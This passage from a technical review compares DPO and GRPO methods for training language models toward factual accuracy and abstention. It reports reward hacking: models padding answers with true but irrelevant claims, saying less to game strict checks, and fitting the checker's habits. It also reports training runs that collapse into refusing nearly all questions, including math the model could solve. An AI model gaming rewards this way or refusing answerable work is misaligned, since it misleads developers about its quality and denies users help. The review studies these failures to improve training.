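Two invented answers to a request for a biography of Lovelace illustrate how the terms interact. One makes 30 claims about her, and 24 are supported. The other makes 32 claims, and 28 are supported, but many of them are about the general history of computing. The judge prefers only the first to the starting model's answer.

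| Reward | Biography | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Precision, and detail with λ at 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Precision, and relevance with μ at 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Only the last version gives the biography the higher score. Even then, relevance is worth just ten points of precision, so padding that raises precision by more than ten points would still increase the score.

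Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained with different versions of the reward:

| Reward for GRPO | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
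| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, so anyone who measured only those would have judged it a success. The win rate fell, however, because the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

The main GRPO model, in the third row, was trained with no reward for detail. It still gave more supported claims than the starting model, as did the model trained on precision alone. The extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain this.

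### How much of GRPO's lead comes from the relevance term

The relevance term and the win rate measure nearly the same thing, because both compare the trained model's answer with the starting model's, though with different judges. GRPO was therefore trained on something close to the test on which it beat DPO, while the DPO pairs reflected only precision and length.

The version of GRPO that rewarded precision alone is a fairer match for DPO:

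| Win rate | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 37.8% | 43.5% |
| Precision and relevance | Not run | 54.4% |

GRPO's lead in the original comparison is 16.6 points, but it shrinks to 5.7 when neither method gets the relevance signal. About two-thirds of the lead therefore appears only when GRPO has the relevance term. That term does not explain GRPO's lead in detail, since GRPO gave slightly more supported claims without it.

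Chen and colleagues did not run DPO on pairs ranked by precision plus relevance. They already had ten fact-checked answers to each prompt, so this would require only the judge's verdicts on those answers and another short DPO run. If the resulting model's win rate came close to 54%, the reward would explain most of GRPO's advantage. In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues used a weaker form of this control. They discarded factuality pairs whose two answers differed a lot in how well they followed the instruction, and their model's win rate did not fall.

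Even in that run, DPO would learn from stored answers, while online reinforcement learning would learn from fresh ones generated during training. Adding a run of online DPO with the same reward would separate the effect of fresh answers from that of the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues' math and chat runs suggest that fresh answers would matter more than the choice of loss.

### Two signals under both algorithms

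Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to running all four combinations in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, with DPO and GRPO on each of two signals.

One signal was FActScore, and the other used a checklist of facts. For each prompt's checklist, a base model wrote eight answers, a checker compared their claims with Wikipedia, and the most important supported claims became a list of about 11 facts. An answer earned reward for covering these facts and not contradicting them. A small model trained on checked claims also scored the truth of each claim in the answer, without looking anything up. For DPO, the best and worst of eight answers under each signal formed a preference pair.

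LongFact, one of the tests, asks for long answers about particular subjects. For recall, the target is 64 supported claims.

| Training | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% | |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0% | 76.5% | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| DPO, checklist and truth | 54.9% | 77.9% | 43.2% | 56.9% |
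| GRPO, checklist and truth | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

With FActScore as the signal, GRPO raised the score about twice as much as DPO, but its win rate was 17.6 points lower. In Chen and colleagues' runs on precision alone, the order was reversed and GRPO still led by 5.7 points, so that lead is not a general rule. The amount of training may explain the difference, because a policy that trains longer against an incomplete reward has more opportunity to exploit what the reward leaves out. Li and colleagues' GRPO runs made two passes through about 13,000 prompts with eight answers each, or some 210,000 answers, and used no KL penalty. Chen and colleagues' run generated about 16,000 answers and kept the penalty.

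Changing the training signal from FActScore to the checklist raised DPO's win rate by 9.7 points on LongFact and by 8.0 on Factory, a set of harder prompts. DPO with a broader reward can therefore recover much of the win rate it loses when trained on precision alone.

GRPO gained far more from the checklist, but this comparison is confounded. GRPO's reward also included a score for general quality, a length penalty and a format check, none of which Li and colleagues used to rank the DPO pairs. They also told the judge to consider comprehensiveness, which favors a model with such high recall. GRPO's precision was only 0.4 points higher than DPO's on LongFact, though it was 7.1 points higher on Factory.

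In *Staying VIGILant* (2026), a DPO method for models that read images did better than a GRPO baseline on hallucination benchmarks and about as well on reasoning, but the two were trained on different signals. The GRPO run rewarded correct answers on POPE, a test of whether a model knows which objects are in a picture, while the DPO method used the difference between the model's behavior with and without the picture. As the paper notes, a model can give a correct answer out of linguistic habit without using the image. Such an answer would still earn the GRPO reward, so the result doesn't show that GRPO is worse at correcting this fault.

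### How policies exploit a fact check

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both precision and detail.

The simplest way to exploit a fact check is to say less, and a strict standard encourages this. Wang and colleagues gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it had support and none otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is entirely correct 36% of the time, and one with five claims 77% of the time. Even after the full deduction, the shorter answer averages 0.57 points, compared with 0.36 for the longer answer with no deduction. The deduction would have to be about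 twice as large for the longer answer to score higher on average.

Their results fit this arithmetic. On LongFact, the number of claims Qwen3-4B made per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2, while the share that were accurate rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Each answer had about two fewer false claims and nine or ten fewer true ones. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies for the shorter answers and found drawbacks in each.

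Li and colleagues varied the balance between their checklist and truth rewards. This time they trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO directly from the base model. LongWiki is another test of long answers, based on Wikipedia.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 66.1% | 68.5% | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
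| Half checklist, half truth | 61.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 94.6% |
| Truth only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 36.8% |

Rewarding truth alone gave the most accurate model but nearly halved its recall on LongWiki. Rewarding the checklist alone produced the highest win rate in the table, but it barely improved accuracy overall and slightly lowered precision on LongFact. Win rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing the most accurate of these models.

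The effect of rewarding detail depends on the starting model and the judge. When Li and colleagues added a reward for the number of claims to the FActScore reward, GRPO's win rate on LongFact rose from 29.6% to 70.3%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding detail without also rewarding relevance lowered the win rate. Li and colleagues' model began with short answers, and their judge was told to value comprehensiveness, whereas Chen and colleagues' model was already detailed and was judged on how well it followed instructions.

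A policy may also adapt to the checker, for instance by favoring phrasings the checker tends to accept. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models to check claims in training and in the final evaluation. Both checks were still versions of VeriScore and relied on web searches, so they could make the same mistakes, and no person verified the results. Li and colleagues separated training and evaluation less, using the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same copy of Wikipedia both to rank their FActScore pairs and to produce their final FActScore results.

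### Invented tool calls

A program can detect some fabrications by reading the answer, without checking it against evidence. In an experiment reported in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025), NVIDIA counted any attempt to call a tool as a fabrication if the system message declared no tools. This definition leaves out subtler errors, such as calling a real tool with an invented film ID.

NVIDIA used the model's solutions to 1,000 math problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions to make about 50,000 preference examples of three types. The first two types, one without tools and one with tools available, favored correct answers over incorrect ones. The third type penalized calls to tools that did not exist. Training lasted 50 steps of 128 examples, so it used at most 6,400 of them. NVIDIA found similar benefits from datasets of 10,000 examples or fewer. The loss also included a small SFT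 term and an explicit KL penalty, which plain DPO lacks.

| Test, without tools | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Invented calls before DPO | Invented calls after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition math) | 80.88% | 84.58% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.15% | 69.19% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

DPO was well suited to this task because the model wrote both answers in every pair, the label was almost never in doubt, and the model had to drop a habit rather than learn a fact. Accuracy also rose, so the model is unlikely to have merely stopped attempting hard problems.

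NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had done comparably well, but its results table has no rate of invented calls for reinforcement learning to compare with the 0.7%.

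## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Fact-checking can lower the score of a false answer, but a model that can't give the correct answer needs an alternative, such as "I don't know." Whether it learns to say this depends on the reward for abstaining. Many question-answering tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is *p* for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing earns more whenever *p* is above 0.

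In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, then guessing does better on average than admitting ignorance, because a random date is right about once in 365 tries.

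The paper argues that pretraining makes some of these errors unavoidable in a base model. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, abstaining may score lower than a passable answer that contains fabrications.

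This is an argument about incentives. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical", but the argument has some experimental support. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes a model's confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of problems.

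### Pricing a wrong answer

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. Answering then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The model should answer only if its confidence is above 50% when *k* is 1, 75% when *k* is 3, and 90% when *k* is 9. When *k* is 0, it should always guess.

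Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold *t* and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a reward of 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for a wrong one, which is the same rule multiplied by 1 − *t*. It also points out the rule's main limitation, that an incentive to act on confidence doesn't make the confidence accurate.

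Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions, so that one model can adapt to any penalty. So far, models have adapted poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one study in which models abstained about as often whatever the stated penalty, and another in which models were still insensitive to the threshold after reinforcement learning with it in the prompt. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better.

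### The same rule as preference pairs

DPO has no explicit reward to which a penalty for wrong answers could be added, but it can use pairs in which a correct answer is preferred to "I don't know" and pairs in which "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer. How confident the model must be before it answers then depends on how many pairs of each kind there are.

Take a set of questions that the model gets right with the same probability *p*, without being able to tell which answers are right. Each answer it gives is paired with "I don't know", and each pair with a wrong answer goes into the dataset *w* times. The best DPO policy then satisfies

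$$\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi(\text{abstain})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{abstain})}\left(\frac{p}{w(1-p)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The number of copies, *w*, plays the same role as the penalty *k*, since training favors answering only when *p* is above *w*/(1 + *w*). But the reference model's habits also affect the result. If that model answers 99 times for every abstention and *w* is 1, the trained model mostly abstains only when *p* is below 39% with β at 0.1, or below 9% with β at 0.5. The KL penalty has the same effect in reinforcement learning, but developers using fact-based rewards often make it very weak. With β at 0.001 and *k* at 1, the same reference model would give a threshold of 49.8%.

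Filtering can also erase the threshold if a developer keeps one pair of each kind for every question that the model gets right only some of the time. A question it gets right one time in ten would then look the same as one it gets right nine times in ten.

The pairs also go out of date. If the model always said that Ada Lovelace died in Paris when the developer sampled it, the dataset ranks "I don't know" above "Paris". If the model later starts to give the correct answer, London, no pair ranks that answer above abstaining. Once the model abstains often, its typical mistake may be abstaining needlessly, which the old dataset was not built to correct. The developer has to sample the model again and rebuild the pairs.

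### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, first released in September 2025, tested what a reward for abstaining does under GRPO. Their binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Their ternary reward differs only in giving 0 for an abstention, so *k* is 1. For four answers to the question of where Lovelace died, the advantages before scaling are:

| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
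|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.25 |
| I don't know | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Paris | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Bath | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

The binary reward scores abstaining no higher than naming the wrong city. With the ternary reward, abstaining becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group. According to the paper, any group with a correct answer discourages abstention, but this example shows that one correct answer isn't always enough to do so. With either reward, the model can't learn to abstain from a group that contains no abstentions, so the method needs a model that already abstains some of the time.

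The training curves for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit this explanation. With the binary reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. With the ternary reward, abstention kept rising in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and fell in groups that also contained a correct answer.

The researchers trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with web pages, then tested on CRAG and three other question sets: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the averages over all four for the same Llama model, with retrieved documents:

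| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

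R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the target answer for questions the model can't answer. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered the share of correct answers by 7.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one.

Wei and colleagues conclude that online training beats DPO, but the two methods taught the model very different thresholds for answering. To build the DPO pairs, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question. If all were wrong, they made "I don't know" the preferred answer, and otherwise they preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. The pairs therefore favored answering even when the model had been right only once in 256 tries, while TruthRL's ternary reward discourages answering when the chance of being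 right is below about 50%. No pair compared a correct answer with an abstention. The third round of iterative DPO gave almost exactly as many correct answers as TruthRL and differed mainly in abstaining less. The labels alone might explain that difference, but they don't explain why the fourth round got worse.

The researchers also tried using the 256-sample test in the reward, giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never got right. This improved results with the binary reward but slightly worsened them with the ternary one. They blame the fixed labels, which don't update as the model's knowledge changes.

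Varying the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. With a correct answer at +1 and a wrong one at −1, an abstention reward of *a* puts it at (1 + *a*)/2. These are the results on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong | Correct minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
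| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward because it has the highest "truthfulness score", but that score is correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the ternary reward. The last column subtracts three points for a wrong answer, and there the +0.5 reward scores highest. The best reward therefore depends on how much a mistake harms the people using the model.

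*TIAR* (2026) criticizes the ternary reward for fixing the threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the question is. Its own reward for abstaining falls from 1, when every attempt at the question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. Abstaining and answering still break even at a 50% success rate, so this reward changes only how strongly training favors one over the other above or below that rate.

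### Binary RAR

TruthRL needs a known answer to every question. Binary RAR, which Chen, Asai and colleagues introduced in October 2025, also works on long answers. A verifier model compares the whole answer with retrieved web documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

An abstention contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward of 1 as a correct answer. With this reward alone, the threshold is 100%, so the model should abstain unless it is certain. The researchers rely on the KL penalty to prevent that. They reason that the smallest change that earns the reward is to keep good answers and replace bad ones.

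In one test, raising the penalty's weight β from 0.001 to 0.003 stopped the model from collecting the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. But the penalty is too weak to fully explain why the trained model still answered so many questions incorrectly. For a model that starts out answering 99 times per abstention, the best policy with β at 0.001 would still abstain at any confidence below 99.5%. The trained Qwen3-8B, which used that β, attempted 45% of the questions in PopQA and got only 40% of those right, so training must have ended far from the optimum. One likely reason is that the researchers stopped a run if the score on any test of the model's other skills fell by more than 10%.

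The table shows the share of false claims in long answers, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and two measures of other abilities for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
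| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore precision | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The DPO pairs were based on VeriScore precision, so the fairest comparison for DPO is the fifth row. Reinforcement learning on that signal removed far more errors than DPO but hurt AlpacaEval results much more. Binary RAR avoided nearly all of that decline. The researchers did not try DPO with the binary reward because the answers to a prompt often all had the same score, which left no pair to train on.

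An all-or-nothing reward can push a model to say less, as it did for Wang and colleagues. Here, claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the model abstained on 55% of questions and answered about 18% of all questions correctly. When told to answer everything, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. A rough comparison of the 18% and 20.6% suggests that it would have got only about one in twenty of the skipped questions right.

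### Refusing questions the model could answer

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline problems it could have solved. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on factual questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The baseline, a Qwen or Llama model without this training, solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, the model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

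TruthRL collapsed too when the researchers replaced the model grading its answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because such a checker rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference. If it rejects enough of them, answering loses points on average even when the model knows the answer.

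A high penalty for wrong answers can have the same effect. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with GRPO. They left out the usual division by the standard deviation, which would have shifted the penalty at which abstaining scores better than answering. The model initially solved 70% of the problems it attempted, so on average that penalty should be about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up attempting at most 3% of new problems. In principle it should have kept answering the problems it could solve more than nine times in ten, but it seems to have learned one policy for the whole set. In the single run with a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, possibly because its accuracy improved before abstaining became its usual response.

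Refusing to answer is especially crude when the answer would be long, because a model may be able to state eight facts about Lovelace correctly and be unsure of two. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, included training to abstain as a baseline. That training cut Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore, which also penalizes missing information, from 65.6 to 30.2.

### Confidence in each claim

Two methods from 2026 let the model drop individual claims instead. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to list its claims with a confidence for each. A final answer is then composed from the claims above a chosen threshold, which a user can change without retraining the model.

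The method uses both DPO and GRPO because GRPO barely improved the confidence scores when Liu and Wang tried it. Sampled answers contain different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were true, not how well the confidence scores matched the accuracy of the claims. For DPO, they took one answer and had another model correct only the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them. They then marked the corrected version as preferred, so the two versions differed only in what the model was meant to learn.

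The measure was the chance that a true claim gets a higher confidence score than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On FactBench, a set of real user requests, this chance was 0.605 before this stage, 0.602 after GRPO and 0.648 after DPO. Training truth and confidence together with GRPO reached at most 0.621, and in such a run about 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9.

GRPO then improved the claims themselves. Each supported claim earned 0.4 and each unsupported one lost 0.6. This applies the same abstention rule to every claim, with a threshold of 60%, so the model gains on average only from claims that are more than 60% likely to be supported. The reward applied only to the words of the claims, not to their confidence scores. The final figure for confidence on FactBench was 0.667, so a false claim still received a higher confidence score than a true one about a third of the time.

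Evidence supported 90.2% of the claims Liu and Wang's model made on LongFact and 65.9% of those it made in biographies. The figures were 79.4% and 47.1% for the GRPO method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose reward combined precision and relevance. Liu and Wang took these baseline figures from the earlier paper. Their model also lists its own claims, while VeriScore had to extract the baseline's, so part of the gap may come from how the claims were identified.

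*Only Say What You Know* achieves its gains without DPO or a reward. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and the step is labeled reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps. The model learns through SFT to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. In a second stage for smaller models, a larger trained model corrects their own outputs.

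| Average VeriScore on five tests | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| RL, VeriScore precision | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| SFT with reliability labels | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Binary RAR barely improved the two smaller Qwen models here, though it had improved the same models a lot in the paper that introduced it. This may be partly due to the measure, because Binary RAR mostly removes false claims without adding true ones, which raises precision more than it raises VeriScore. The two stages of the new method together raised Qwen3-8B's score on biographies from 39.9 to 49.6, while giving the model retrieved documents without this training raised it to 84.4.

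## Whether the reported gains hold up under independent testing

Most of the evidence for factuality training comes from the people who devised the methods. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first attempt by outsiders to rebuild five of these methods and compare them on equal terms. FLAME (DPO), by Lin and colleagues, and FactAlign (KTO) train offline. KnowRL (GRPO), FAITH (PPO) and FactGRPO (Dr. GRPO) train online. "FactGRPO" is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation.

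None of the five reproduced in full, and none clearly improved on the starting model in a common test. But several of the rebuilt versions were much smaller than the originals or lacked something the originals depended on, so some of the failures don't count against the method.

### Rebuilding each method in its original setup

The table compares published gains with those of the rebuilt or released models, in percentage points.

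| Measure | Original paper | Amatya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography FActScore, relative to ordinary SFT and DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign: F1, released Llama 3 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign: F1, Gemma 2B, retrained without general data | +24.8 (with general data) | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, released model | +0.7 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
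| FAITH: precision added by PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's gain in accuracy partly held up in the retest, but its helpfulness did not. GPT-4 Turbo preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary version's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, so the retest used substitutes, which may explain some of the gap. In both papers, FLAME scored slightly higher on biographies after SFT than after the DPO stage that followed. DPO on factuality pairs did less harm than ordinary DPO, but it did not improve biography accuracy.

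*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) applied KTO to single sentences as well as whole answers, counting a sentence as good only if evidence supported every claim in it. Gemma 2B's F1 score rose from 61.7 to 86.5, mainly because its answers grew from 67 claims to 135, while precision rose by only 2 points. Without general preference data, one round of training left F1 at 61.3, and the model often repeated itself. Amatya and colleagues left out the same data when they retrained Gemma, so their negative result agrees with Huang and Chen's earlier finding. The released Llama model did better, making 19% fewer unsupported claims than its starting model with about the same number of claims overall.

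KnowRL's score rose more than the original paper reported, but the score leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated a small adapter instead of the whole model. Its average reward barely rose, so it is weak evidence about full training. But the short run can't fully explain the difference from the original results, because a gap had already appeared after SFT. In the original paper, SFT alone raised precision by about 10 points on both biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking requests. In the rebuilt version, SFT on the same released examples left both scores within 0.2 points of the starting model's. After reinforcement learning, only 60% of answers on Alpaca-Fact followed the required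 format of reasoning before the answer, so the model may often have skipped the reasoning that the method is supposed to teach.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled six answers to each training question and used them to describe in words whether the model knew the answer. They added this description to the prompt, trained the model with SFT and PPO, and had another model correct its answers using retrieved passages. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three sets of questions. Precision is the share of correct answers among questions the model is judged to know.

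| Training | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 61.5% |
| DPO | 64.3% |
| SFT with the description in the prompt | 72.3% |
| The same, then PPO | 73.8% |
| The same, then correction with retrieved passages | 74.3% |

FAITH beat DPO by 10 points, but it was already 8 points ahead before PPO began. The paper is therefore poor evidence that PPO works better than DPO, whether or not its small PPO gain reproduces. Amatya and colleagues left out the retrieval stage because they lacked its training data. They contacted the teams behind all five papers. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication, and it sent the data too late for the runs.

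### One model and one set of tests

No single model or test set appears in all five original papers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* found a similar variety of benchmarks and models in research on methods that leave the model unchanged. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and used the same tests for each. The last column counts only claims that address the prompt.

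| Model | TruthfulQA, correct | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, abstained | Biography precision | Biography F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 0.342 |
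| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 0% | 37.4% | 0.036 |

Only two gains over the starting model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in precision on relevant claims in biographies, which is an artifact of its answers averaging three words. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column, which was no longer significant when the researchers raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23.

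FactGRPO lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH lost about 25. They did even worse on SimpleQA if wrong answers matter more than correct ones. The starting model got 15% of the questions wrong. FactGRPO got 53% wrong and FAITH 95%, because both abstained much less.

Reinforcement learning did not cause these losses, although both methods train online. After SFT alone, the two models already scored 23.6% and 16.5% on TruthfulQA, and FactGRPO abstained on only about 42% of SimpleQA questions. FAITH's SFT examples have very short answers, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Dong and colleagues define their task as answering short questions, so biographies are an unfair test of FAITH, though the paper presents it as a general way to improve factuality.

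Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little, but their results don't settle this because neither kind of training had much effect. After SFT, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than 3 points. Each method also had its own reward and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. They tested FLAME without a central part of its design, since its SFT answers came from Llama 2 70B and people instead of the model being trained. They trained each method once, with adapters, on a single 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models or longer training might give different results.

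### Irrelevant claims and the case for reward hacking

FactGRPO's reward gives credit for true claims that don't answer the question. One trained model responded to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez by saying it had no information about him, then adding that garden designers consider climate and soil. The response scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward. The run didn't include the relevance term, but adding it could change the reward by at most 0.1.

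Amatya and colleagues attribute supported but irrelevant claims to reward hacking, but their figures give little evidence that the model learned to make such claims from the reward. In biographies, about 12% of supported claims were irrelevant before training and 11% after FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, the share rose only from 20% to 25%. The full-scale runs by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues provide better evidence of reward hacking, because a reward for precision and detail raised both but made the answers less helpful.

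Other rewards had more basic faults on long answers. KnowRL's fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but open-ended prompts don't supply one, so the check gave no useful signal on them. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, FLAME's reward scored the starting model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. If training hasn't raised a method's own reward, the problem is more likely weak training than reward hacking.

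### Runs that collapsed into refusals

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained reasoning models with a reward of 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They added a point for the right format and up to another point based on the share of claims in the reasoning that evidence supported. On 300 SimpleQA questions, the share that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered wrongly fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. The model got five questions right before training and five after, so the whole improvement came from refusals. When refusals were scored −1 instead, the model answered 78.7% of the questions wrongly.

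Amatya and colleagues found that the code released with KnowRL used a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. Their training runs show how easily the method collapses:

| Run | Refusals, first fifth of training | Refusals, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| SFT first, paper's learning rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| No SFT, paper's learning rate | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| SFT first, released learning rate | 0.9% | 98.4% |
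| No SFT, released learning rate | 65.2% | 100% |

A bug in the fact check had also cut the number of claims it found by more than half, but fixing the bug did not prevent the collapse.

The reward makes this outcome likely. Leaving aside the format and fact-check terms, a refusal receives a higher average reward than an attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds, as it nearly always is on questions as hard as SimpleQA's. SFT beforehand may have helped prevent collapse by making refusals so rare that GRPO had few to reinforce. The stable run avoided collapse, but the model did not learn to refuse selectively.

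One might expect the KL penalty to keep the model answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it can fail. In their simplified model, the update to the log-odds of answering, *v*, is proportional to

$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

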